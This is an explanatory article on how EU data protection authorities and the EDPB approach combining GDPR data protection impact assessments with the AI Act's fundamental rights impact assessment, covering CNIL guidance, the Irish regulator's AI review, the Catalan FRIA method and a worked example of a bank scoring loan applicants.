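# EU data protection authorities on combining AI assessments with data protection impact assessments

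## The two assessments and the rule that links them

European Union law can require an organisation to write two assessments before it uses an AI system on people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from some organisations that use high-risk AI systems. These are systems in categories that the Act lists, such as credit scoring or recruitment. A city council that wants software to rank applications for housing benefit may have to write both assessments for the same software and applicants.

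Since 2021, data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that enforce data protection law in each country, have addressed whether the council must write one document or two. Two EU bodies have done the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is where the national authorities and the EDPS agree common positions. Roughly, they all say that the law contains two duties, that a DPIA already covers much of what the AI assessment requires, and that one document may serve for both if it meets the requirements of each law. In the same texts, they have often also argued about whether data protection authorities should supervise the AI Act, which is a separate question.

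### The data protection impact assessment

The DPIA is the responsibility of the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The standard guide to the duty is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which its successor, the EDPB, took over in 2018. A controller may hand the work to someone else, inside or outside the organisation, but remains accountable for it. It must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" the views of the people whose data it will use. It must do the assessment before the processing starts and review it when the risks change.

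Article 35 GDPR requires a DPIA only where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35(3) gives three cases:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data or political opinions, or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
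- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

These are examples, not a closed list, so the Working Party drew up nine criteria for everything else:

1. evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data, which for the Working Party includes location and payment data;
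5. processing on a large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets in ways people would not reasonably expect;
7. data about vulnerable people, among them children, patients, asylum seekers and employees;
8. innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions;
9. processing that in itself keeps people from exercising a right or from using a service or contract, as when a bank screens loan applicants against a credit database.

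In most cases a controller can presume that processing which meets two of the nine criteria needs a DPIA. Sometimes one criterion is enough. However, the Working Party's examples include a single doctor's patient records, which meet two criteria (sensitive data and vulnerable people) but probably need no DPIA. A controller that decides against a DPIA despite the criteria should record its reasons and the data protection officer's view. The Working Party recommended doing a DPIA when it is unclear whether one is needed.

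High-risk AI systems that handle personal data will almost always meet this test. Software that scores job applicants meets the first criterion and, depending on how the employer uses the score, probably the second. The eighth may carry less weight than it did in 2017, since machine learning is hardly new in credit scoring, but a credit-scoring system meets enough of the other criteria.

Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents of a DPIA. The controller must describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures it will take to address those risks and demonstrate compliance. The Article 29 Working Party interprets "rights and freedoms" as primarily concerning data protection and privacy, but says the phrase may also involve freedom of speech,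 thought, movement and religion, liberty, and the prohibition of discrimination. The case for assessing AI risks inside a DPIA depends heavily on including these other rights. If the Working Party is right to include them, a DPIA must already cover the risk that a scoring system disadvantages women or migrants, provided that risk comes from the processing of personal data.

Most DPIAs never leave the organisation. The controller has no duty to publish them, although the Working Party thought that a published summary could build trust. If the planned measures still leave a high risk, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins and to hand over the full DPIA. The authority can also demand a DPIA at any other time. A controller can be fined up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for skipping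 a required DPIA, doing it wrongly or failing to consult.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The FRIA is newer than the DPIA. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include it, so in their joint opinion on the proposal that year, the EDPB and the EDPS could rely only on the DPIA for an assessment by the organisation using the system. Legislators later added the FRIA, which became Article 27 of the Act.

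Deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system in their own work, are responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Providers, who develop systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own name, do not have to carry one out. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the Commission's online edition of the provision, requires bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services to assess any high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must carry out a FRIA only for systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or that assess risks or set prices in life and health insurance.

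The two duties therefore overlap only in part. A private company that buys software to filter job applications uses a high-risk system and will almost certainly have to carry out a DPIA, but not a FRIA. A bank that scores loan applicants must carry out both. The GDPR sets an open test of risk that each controller applies to its own plans, whereas the AI Act has a fixed list of deployers that must carry out a FRIA.

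A FRIA must contain six items:

- a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- how long and how often it intends to use it;
- the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information from the provider;
- how it will carry out human oversight;
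- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The list in Article 27 is more operational than the one in Article 35(7) GDPR, which has nothing as concrete as the items on human oversight and complaints. But Article 27's list has no item on necessity and proportionality, so a deployer could in principle complete it without explaining why it needs the system at all. Article 27 also has no rule on seeking the views of the people affected.

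The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment carried out by the provider. The deployer must update the information when any of the six items changes. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems, of the results and submit a completed template. Article 27 exempts a deployer from notification only in exceptional cases. It also has no equivalent of prior consultation. A deployer that finds a serious remaining risk must report its results, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for advice.

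| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The controller, public or private | Public bodies and private providers of public services; any deployer for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Trigger | Processing likely to result in a high risk | First use of a high-risk system that Article 27 covers |
| Object assessed | The processing of personal data | The use of the AI system in the deployer's own processes |
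| Rights covered | Mainly data protection and privacy, but other rights too | Fundamental rights in general |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, if high risk remains or on request | The market surveillance authority, as a rule in every case |

The row on rights leaves out some uncertainty. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies, while the DPIA guidelines name fewer than ten, and only as examples. In practice, this difference may be one of emphasis. The two assessments differ more clearly in their object. If an AI system harms people through something other than the use of their personal data, the harm belongs in a FRIA and has no obvious place in a DPIA.

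### The linking rules

As passed in 2024, Article 27(4) of the AI Act required the FRIA to "complement" a deployer's DPIA if that DPIA already met some of the FRIA obligations. The same rule covered the DPIAs that police and other criminal justice authorities write under a separate directive. On its face, this made the DPIA the base document and the FRIA a supplement that filled the gaps. But a deployer could not tell from the word "complement" whether to add a chapter to the DPIA, write a second document that left out the shared parts, or write a complete second document that repeated them. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, took the Act to allow reuse of the DPIA and treated both assessments as processes for handling information, aiming to automate the overlap.

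That wording is no longer the law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament and Council regulation meant to simplify the Act, replaced Article 27(4) and (5) and left the first three paragraphs unchanged. Many explanations of the FRIA predate the change, and the Commission's online edition of the Act has continued to carry the 2024 wording. The new paragraph 4 still applies where the DPIA already meets some of the obligations, but the deployer "may" now cross-refer in the FRIA to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include the relevant parts in the FRIA itself.

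The change turns a mandatory relation between the two assessments into an option for the deployer. It also reverses which document draws on the other, so the FRIA must now be complete and the DPIA is a source for it. The deployer may avoid repeating work, but having a DPIA does not excuse it from completing the FRIA or notifying the results. Under the new paragraph 5, the Commission's AI Office must design the official template so that deployers can refer to the DPIA or insert parts of it.

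The option also does not shorten the DPIA. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions unrelated to impact assessments, so an organisation that prefers a single document must still satisfy Article 35 in full. A market surveillance authority that does not hold the DPIA can make little use of a FRIA full of cross-references to it, and the new paragraph does not settle whether the deployer must also send the cited sections.

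Article 26(9) makes a second link, from the provider to the DPIA. When deployers of high-risk systems carry out a DPIA, they must use the information the provider gives them under Article 13, essentially the instructions for use. This addresses an old problem, that controllers often know little about how the products they buy work. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party was already urging product makers to share useful information with controllers. It gave the example of a smart meter manufacturer, whose own DPIA could inform that of the utility company installing the meters, although the utility still had to assess its particular use. Article 26(9) divides the work in the same way. It applies more widely than the FRIA, because it covers private employers that use recruitment software as well as councils and banks.

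The 2026 regulation amended Article 96 to add Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission is to issue guidelines, but it did not change Article 26 itself. The guidelines may cover how to use a provider's information in a DPIA.

### When the duties apply

The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The new date for Annex III systems, and so for the FRIA, is 2 December 2027. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

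Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. On this wording, a private lender that keeps an older scoring system unchanged would not need to carry out a FRIA for it. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026 that accompanied the draft, gives December 2027 as the date for deployers without mentioning these exceptions.

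The postponement also covers Articles 13 and 26. Until December 2027, a controller assessing a bought-in AI system has no right under the AI Act to the provider's information. It must get that information by contract or, where the supplier processes data on its behalf, through the supplier's GDPR duty to assist. The DPIA requirement has no grace period. A council that starts using software to rank benefit applications in spring 2027 will have to complete a DPIA before the software processes the first application, but will not yet have to complete a FRIA.

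## The DPIA as the main tool for AI risks

Data protection authorities had chosen the DPIA as the main assessment for AI well before the FRIA existed. In 2021 the EDPB and the EDPS explained who should assess what, and the French authority, CNIL, later set out what an AI developer's DPIA should contain.

### The provider assesses first, the user in context

The argument starts with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), which the two bodies adopted eight weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal required providers to assess the risks of their systems. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that rule but thought it missed the controller, who mattered more under the GDPR and in most cases is the organisation that uses the system. For example, an organisation that runs facial recognition is a controller, but the proposal's duties for providers would not bind it.

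A provider also cannot foresee every use of its product. Its assessment will be general, so the user has to follow it with a DPIA, which is more detailed and considers the system's technical characteristics, the use case and the specific context. A company that sells benefit-ranking software to a council can measure how often the ranking goes wrong on its own test data, but it cannot know that the council's records on recent migrants are incomplete, or that caseworkers with forty files a day will follow the ranking without opening the files. The council has this information, and whether the software harms anyone may depend on it.

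The EDPB and EDPS also explained that a controller interprets the GDPR's test for high risk independently of the AI Act. But if the Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its impact on fundamental rights, the system is presumed to be high-risk under the GDPR too, to the extent that it processes personal data. If a system is not high-risk under the Act, its user must still apply the GDPR's test and may still have to carry out a DPIA.

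A DPIA can therefore catch uses that the Act's list misses. The two bodies warned that a closed list could have a "black-and-white effect", and said the list left out insurance premiums, the assessment of medical treatments and health research. Legislators later added life and health insurance. The two bodies also stressed that a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful to use. Nor does the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. They wanted third parties to audit compliance with data protection law before a system could carry the mark, using the provider's initial assessment as part of the evidence.

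The provider and the user each write an assessment, at different times and with different knowledge. The two bodies wanted the user's assessment to build on the provider's, but did not propose merging them. Article 26(9) of the Act now similarly requires deployers to use the provider's information in their DPIAs.

The EDPB and EDPS complained that parts of the draft AI Act left out risks to groups and to society as a whole, such as group discrimination or effects on the expression of political opinions in public spaces. They recommended that these risks be "equally assessed and mitigated", but they did not say that the DPIA should fill the gap. It may not be able to, because Article 35(7) GDPR concerns risks to data subjects, meaning the people whose data the controller processes. Cameras that deter thousands of people from joining a protest may do little harm to each person but great harm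 to public life, and an assessment that rates the risk person by person could score it as low.

The DPIA was the only assessment the two bodies recommended for users, though they knew of a broader alternative. In a footnote, they cited the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which in 2020 had urged public and private organisations to assess how AI could harm fundamental rights.

There is a good case for that choice because the organisation that knows the context writes the DPIA, and must do so for any risky processing, even if legislators did not foresee that use. Fines and the rule on prior consultation help enforce this duty. The clearest limit is that the duty covers only the processing of personal data. Software that selects buildings for safety inspections using only structural data could neglect poor districts, but would not require a DPIA. The EDPB and EDPS acknowledged that the proposal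 also covered systems that do not process personal data, but expected most AI systems within its scope to process some.

### CNIL's rules for developers

CNIL turned the general position into working rules in a series of how-to sheets for AI developers. The sheet on impact assessments, *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), covers building training datasets and training models on them. A provider that does this with personal data is usually a controller itself. CNIL therefore starts at an earlier stage than the joint opinion, requiring the provider to carry out a DPIA for its own development work before any customer starts theirs.

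CNIL considers five of the Working Party's nine criteria particularly relevant to AI development: sensitive or highly personal data, large-scale collection, data about vulnerable people, combined datasets and innovative use. It keeps the presumption that a DPIA is required when at least two criteria are met. However, a developer must also do a DPIA when fewer than two apply if the dataset poses significant risks, for example of misuse, a data breach or discrimination. A developer need not do one, even when several criteria apply, if it can establish with sufficient certainty that people face no high risk.

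Using AI does not automatically count as innovative. CNIL looks at the general state of technical knowledge, so a technique can be new to a company without being innovative. The criterion covers new techniques whose risks are still poorly understood, but not methods that developers have validated over several years and tested in real conditions. CNIL's example of a new technique, deep learning, is now dated. Deep learning runs in ordinary phones and call centres, and much of it should no longer count as innovative under CNIL's own test. "Large scale" refers to the number of people rather than the amount of data, so thousands of hours of recordings of a dozen speakers would hardly qualify.

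CNIL adds two rules that make much of this counting unnecessary. It presumes that a DPIA is necessary for developing any system that is high-risk under the AI Act, if developing or deploying the system involves personal data. It also requires a DPIA for developing a foundation model or general-purpose AI system if personal data are involved, because usually nobody can list all the system's uses in advance.

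The second rule is more demanding, since the AI Act does not treat such models as high-risk by default. CNIL reasons that the models' spread and later uses could harm both the people in the training data and the people affected when the system is used on them. It also says that a developer that shares or publishes its DPIA makes compliance easier for everyone who builds on the model, especially if the model is open source.

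But if nobody can list the uses, it is hard to see what the developer should assess. CNIL's later summary of its recommendations, *AI system development* (2026), contains a partial answer, although CNIL gives it as advice on defining a purpose. The developer of a general-purpose system should state what type of system it is building and what the system will technically be able to do. As good practice, it can also name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, the functions it has excluded by design and the conditions of use. Even without predicting every customer, the developer of an image model can state whether the model can identify strangers from photographs and whether it has blocked that function, and a DPIA can assess both points.

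The scope of the DPIA depends on what the provider knows about the final use:

| The provider's situation | What CNIL expects |
|---|---|
| It knows the final use and will be the controller for it | One general DPIA for the whole processing, with the risks of both phases |
| It knows the final use, but a customer will be the controller | The provider may offer the customer a model DPIA; the customer must still do its own |
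| It does not know the final use | The provider assesses development only; whoever controls the later use checks whether that use needs a DPIA |

Some risks only become clear once the user has calibrated the system under real conditions, so CNIL expects controllers to revise the DPIA as they learn more. The model DPIA in the middle row of the table is useful but a little risky. It contains what the provider knows about its product, which a small council could never find out alone. But the provider has little reason to dwell on how the product might fail, and a busy customer may sign the document as it stands.

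### The risks CNIL puts into the DPIA

CNIL asks developers to take account of eight kinds of risk:

- misuse of the training data, particularly after a data breach;
- automated discrimination that enters during development, for instance because the system performs worse for some groups;
- fabricated content about real people, which can damage their reputations;
- decisions that are automated in practice, because staff cannot check the system's output or fear the consequences of contradicting it;
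- attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data, planting a backdoor or reconstructing data from the model;
- loss of confidentiality if someone extracts personal data from the system;
- systemic and serious ethical risks, including effects on the democratic functioning of society and on fundamental rights;
- people's loss of control over data they have published online, where developers collect it in bulk.

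Developers must examine these risks for each data source and for the combined dataset. They must do the same for a pre-trained model from another company, and may use information from that company in their analysis.

The list covers much more than privacy. The fourth item is close to the human oversight part of a FRIA, and most people would expect to find the second and seventh in a rights assessment. If developers followed the list seriously, a FRIA would have less to add for systems that use personal data.

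CNIL's list of risks is broader than its method for assessing them, however. It describes the DPIA as rating the likelihood and severity of risks to individuals whose data the controller could collect. That works for a data breach and reasonably well for discrimination, but "democratic functioning" has no obvious place on such a scale. The measures CNIL suggests also address some risks better than others. Against leaks and re-identification, it suggests homomorphic encryption (computing on data while they stay encrypted), differential privacy (adding noise so that results reveal little about any one person), federated learning (training without gathering the data in one place) and synthetic data. Against bias, it suggests audits, including simulated attacks on the system. For effects on democracy, the closest measure is an ethics committee, where people can discuss the problem but which does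 not reduce it by itself.

### Reusing the provider's documentation

The sheet is also an early source for the idea of a single document. CNIL allows a developer to base its DPIA on the documentation that the AI Act requires, provided the DPIA contains everything that Article 35 GDPR requires. It added that the European authorities were working on more precise rules and would, as part of that work, explore "the possibility of working only on a single document".

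CNIL was writing about the provider's technical documentation, which Annex IV of the Act requires for a high-risk system before it goes on the market. It had in mind a provider that is also a controller and so has to describe the same training data twice. The sheet does not mention the FRIA, and Article 27(4) concerns the deployer's paperwork, not the provider's. Even for the provider, CNIL saw only a partial overlap. Some systems that are not high-risk under the Act still need a DPIA, and the controller is responsible for the DPIA, while the documentation is mainly the provider's responsibility.

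CNIL restricts the how-to sheets to the development phase, which weakens the overall position. The joint opinion relies mainly on the user, who knows the context, but CNIL wrote its detailed list of risks for the developer, who often does not. A council can and probably should use the list, but the list does not cover checking the council's own records or what happens to an applicant whom the software ranks last. In 2024 CNIL promised that it would later describe measures for deploying generative AI. According to *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, CNIL published guidance in July 2026 on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence.

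CNIL's 2025 sheets on legitimate interest and web scraping also cover only development. Legitimate interest is the GDPR's legal basis for processing that serves a real need of the controller or someone else and does not override people's rights. According to CNIL's summary, the sheets describe safeguards that a developer could list in its DPIA, such as steps to stop a model memorising its training data, and a right to object before collection begins, with a reasonable delay before training.

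The same summary gives the DPIA another function, as a record of where data came from. A developer that reuses a public dataset should check, and document in the DPIA or elsewhere, that:

- the description of the dataset names its source;
- the dataset is not manifestly the product of a crime, and no court or authority has ordered its removal or banned its use;
- there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness;
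- it contains no sensitive data or data on offences, or the developer has made additional checks.

CNIL considers these four checks generally enough and does not ask the developer to verify that the dataset's makers met every GDPR duty. Anyone who buys data from a broker must make the same checks.

### What the Irish authority found in practice

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads their supervision under the GDPR. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a review of five years of this work on AI. The review covers supervision, which the authority keeps separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss a product with the authority voluntarily, ideally before any processing starts, and the authority tries to get them to change the design before the product reaches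 the European market. Companies should be writing their DPIAs at this stage.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents. A quarter of its contacts with controllers now concern AI, and 79% of those concern generative AI, according to Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan, whom Linkomies quotes in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Engagement is voluntary, but the authority often initiates it. In 2025 it held 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* states that the authority initiated 57% of the engagements.

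In its annual report for 2024, the Data Protection Commission urged controllers to do DPIAs for AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Arthur Cox concludes from the next annual report that the authority welcomes contact at the DPIA or design stage. The glossary of the authority's 2026 review defines a DPIA as an assessment of the impact of planned high-risk processing "on the protection of personal data". This wording follows Article 35(1) GDPR, and it makes it harder to argue that a DPIA should cover every AI risk. Risks to rights and freedoms in general determine whether a controller must do a DPIA, but on this wording the DPIA itself assesses the impact on data protection. Article 35(7), however, tells the controller to assess the risks to rights and freedoms as well. The broader reading is probably better, but a controller could cite the Article 35(1) wording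 to justify a narrower assessment.

The results also mostly concern data protection in the narrow sense. Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. The *DPC AI Insights Report*, the Data Protection Commission's own summary of the review, claims significant improvements in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. According to Woollacott, transparency came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions. Arthur Cox describes a case in which the authority raised concerns about a chatbot of the online marketplace Etsy, and the company added a link to its help centre and a reference to retention periods in its privacy policy. The review has separate sections on children and automated decision-making, but none on discrimination or effects on society.

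The Irish experience is decent evidence that early contact with an authority improves how AI products handle personal data, though the authority is reporting on its own work. It is weak evidence that DPIAs deal with the broader harms on CNIL's list. The companies mostly made language models and recommender systems, and a study of councils and banks might have found more discrimination.

The review also shows companies resisting openness, with some arguing that people could evade a fraud-detection system if they knew of it. The authority answered that informing people afterwards, however fully, does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand. The companies' argument will come up again over publishing DPIAs. CNIL recommends publishing them in whole or in part, but allows companies to hold back business secrets and security details.

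On 4 December 2026 the authority said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been engaging with global technology companies about AI agents and related model training. Agents are hard to assess in a DPIA. CNIL's scheme assumes that someone eventually knows the final use, but the company that runs a general-purpose agent may not know what its customers will use it for.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

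On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on the automated collection of online data to train models, and took comments until 30 October. They cover private organisations that scrape data for training or reuse a scraped dataset. The EDPB calls scraping a large-scale activity that often happens without people's knowledge and poses particular risks to their rights. Most scraping for AI would meet at least two of the nine criteria on that description. The guidelines nevertheless have no chapter on DPIAs. Their chapters deal with the roles of the organisations involved, the data protection principles, the legal basis and sensitive data.

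The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping bring up the DPIA under transparency. A controller need not inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but must then publish a privacy notice. The law firm Sidley, in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), lists carrying out a DPIA and publishing it among the further measures to consider. This seems weaker than CNIL's rule that training a general-purpose model on personal data requires a DPIA. The two are consistent if Article 35 already requires most scrapers to carry out a DPIA, since the extra safeguard would then be publishing it. The EDPB could usefully say so in the final version.

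The draft puts many of the broader harms into another exercise, the balancing test for legitimate interest. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), a controller must weigh the chance that mass collection makes people censor themselves, that someone uses the model to profile them or unmask an anonymous author, and that the model produces deepfakes. The EDPB thus treats freedom of expression and dignity as part of data protection analysis, which supports the broad reading of "rights and freedoms". But a developer may then examine the same harm in both a DPIA and a legitimate interests assessment before starting work on the AI Act.

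*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an article on Privacy World, the blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, raises an objection that applies beyond the draft. The EDPB concedes that a controller that scrapes without fixed targets may not know what it has collected, and that personal data cannot easily be removed from a trained model. Yet it asks for precise collection criteria in advance and counts output filters as measures that reduce the impact on people. The article objects that filters only hide the data, which remain in the model. In practice, the controller can document its efforts, so compliance comes closer to "a defensible record of diligence" than to a demonstrable reduction in harm.

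The article does not discuss DPIAs, but the criticism fits them well. A DPIA has to describe the processing before it starts, and the developer of a large model can describe its sources and filters far better than the data that gets through them. If the developer then rates a risk as low because it has installed an output filter, it has assessed what users will see but not what an attacker might extract. CNIL's list includes extraction as a separate risk, so a developer doing a careful DPIA would catch the mistake.

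## A separate rights assessment that shares a document with the DPIA

CNIL widens the DPIA to cover most of the risks of an AI system. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises Catalonia's public sector and private bodies that carry out public functions, instead treats the FRIA as a separate analysis with its own questions and its own method for rating harm. It wants to put the FRIA in the same file as the DPIA, so an organisation would describe its project only once for both assessments.

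One reason to want a separate analysis is that most of the AI Act is about providers. While legislators were still negotiating the Act, the data rights agency AWO (2023) noted in a legal opinion on FRIAs, hosted by the campaign group Avaaz, that classifying a system as high-risk creates obligations primarily for its provider. The EDPB and EDPS had already pointed out that the provider cannot foresee every use of the system.

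### The Catalan method

APDCAT presented its FRIA method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, led the working group that developed it. The group came from DPD en xarxa, the authority's network of data protection officers, and APDCAT says it worked on AI projects from public and private organisations in the network. Mantelero had already set out the elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). APDCAT (2025) reported that by October 2025 Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the Catalan model as a reference.

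The deployer first answers a questionnaire about the system and its context, and selects the rights that the system could affect. It then gives four ratings for each right:

- probability, or how likely the harm is;
- exposure, or how many of the people concerned it could reach;
- gravity, or how serious it would be for them;
- effort, or how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

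The method combines the ratings for probability and exposure into the likelihood of harm, and those for gravity and effort into its severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall impact on that right. The deployer then chooses measures against the harm and rates the impact on the right again.

A DPIA usually rates only likelihood and severity. The rating of the effort needed to undo an error is probably the most useful addition, because equally serious errors can differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse. For example, a council that wrongly stops a family's benefit can pay the arrears later, but it cannot give back a home the family lost in the meantime.

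Mantelero has since written a related method for EU-funded research, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which the Commission's research department published as advice, not as official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method uses four-level scales for likelihood and severity, gives no numerical scores and does not allow averaging across rights. With averaging, a bank that protects its data well could use a low privacy risk to offset a high risk of discrimination.

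On 7 October 2026 APDCAT published free software for the Catalan method. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a program that takes the user through six steps, recalculates the risk after the user enters mitigation measures, and exports a report in PDF or Word. It runs on the user's own computer without remote connections. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. This is a serious limit, because a deployer that rates every probability as low will get a report that shows low risks.

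The program covers only the FRIA. APDCAT has a separate program for the DPIA, which it renewed in 2025, so an organisation that uses both probably has to enter its project description twice or copy it from one to the other. The automatic reuse that Pandit and Rintamäki had in mind still seems to be missing.

### How the combined template works

The two assessments do share a document. When APDCAT renewed the DPIA program, it said that its network was integrating the FRIA model with the DPIA to reduce the burden on organisations. The result, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, is an undated 64-page form now available on the network's website.

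| Part | Pages | What the organisation writes |
|---|---|---|
| Project description | 4–12 | Personal data, processing operations, the AI system, the organisations involved |
| Tests of need | 13–19 | Whether the project needs a DPIA and, separately, whether it needs a FRIA |
| DPIA | 20–59 | Necessity and proportionality, people's rights over their data, data security |
| FRIA | 60–64 | Scoping questionnaire, ratings for each right, risk management |

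The form opens with six yes-or-no questions. One is whether the project uses personal data, so the form also covers AI systems that use none. Another is whether the AI could affect the fundamental rights of the individuals concerned "or third parties", which goes beyond the people whose data the organisation holds. The user must also say whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such item, so the shared form gives a deployer a check that a FRIA alone would not.

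It makes sense to ask separately whether each assessment is required, since a single question about "high risk" would confuse the GDPR's open test with the AI Act's fixed list.

The balance between the other two parts is less convincing. The DPIA part takes up forty pages, eighteen of them on data security, and the FRIA part takes up five. The real difference is smaller, because the user fills in the FRIA ratings again for every affected right. The FRIA part is also short partly by design. According to Rijo, the Turin university concluded from the method's test cases that an assessment could do without long checklists. Still, anyone who works through the form in order will probably be tired by the time they reach the FRIA on page 60, after a long stretch about security controls.

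The parts also overlap, because the DPIA part has its own heading on risks to people, thirty pages before the FRIA. Its security chapter calculates risk from impact and probability, without separate ratings for exposure and effort. The file therefore contains two methods of rating risk, and the same harm could be rated "medium" under one and "high" under the other. An organisation should explain any such difference so that readers know which rating to rely on.

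### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys AI software to score loan applicants. The software uses their income, account history and existing debts. It automatically rejects the applicants with the lowest scores, and loan officers decide the rest.

As a lender, the bank needs both assessments. If it used AI only to detect financial fraud, it would probably still need the DPIA but not the FRIA, since Annex III of the AI Act excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring.

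| Content | DPIA | FRIA | In the shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software, its data, its supplier and the lending process | Required | Required | Once |
| Necessity, legal basis, storage periods, security | Required | Not required | Once, in the DPIA part |
| How long and how often the bank will use the software | Useful | Required | Once, in the description |
| Human review of the scores | Relevant above all where the software decides alone | Required in every case | Facts once, assessment twice |
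| Discrimination | A risk to applicants from the use of their data | An effect on a specific right, with four ratings | Twice, with cross-references |
| Last step | A decision on whether to go ahead | Notification of the results | Twice |

Discrimination is the clearest example of why the bank cannot copy one part of the document into the other. Say the software gives low scores to people with a short credit history in the country, many of them recent migrants. In the DPIA, the bank considers whether the data are accurate, whether it uses them fairly, and how applicants can contest a decision. It might add foreign credit records and send every low score based on a short history to a loan officer.

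In the FRIA, the bank starts from the right not to suffer discrimination. It estimates how likely the software is to treat migrants worse, what share of them it could affect, how serious a refusal is and how hard it is to reverse. Correcting a score a month later solves most of the problem for someone who wanted a new sofa, but someone who was buying a flat may have lost it to another buyer by then. The bank has met its duty to correct the data in both cases, and only the FRIA ratings show the difference. Based on those ratings, the bank might decide to review refused mortgages within days and small loans more slowly.

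The shared file also makes it easier to notice a conflict between the two assessments. To find out whether the software disadvantages migrants, the bank may need data on applicants' origin, which data protection law discourages it from collecting. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, notes that the 2026 amendments gave more scope to process personal data to detect and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary", with safeguards. If the bank's privacy team and its credit risk team write separate assessments, one team may promise never to hold data that the other needs for its tests.

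Updates are harder to combine, because different changes trigger updates to the FRIA and the DPIA. A new complaints procedure could mean updating only the FRIA, while a new storage provider might affect only the DPIA. The bank should therefore date and approve the parts separately, even if it keeps them in one file.

### The EDPB's position and the two official forms

The EDPB seems likely to accept a shared document. It is preparing joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, discussed them in Dublin at a 2026 conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Roccia reported in June that the guidelines could let organisations cover both assessments in one document. Pažereckaitė added that organisations that need a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA too, but that those that need a DPIA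 do not always need a FRIA.

These conference remarks do not bind the EDPB. Roccia expected a first draft soon and thought the EDPB and the Commission could adopt the final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December 2026.

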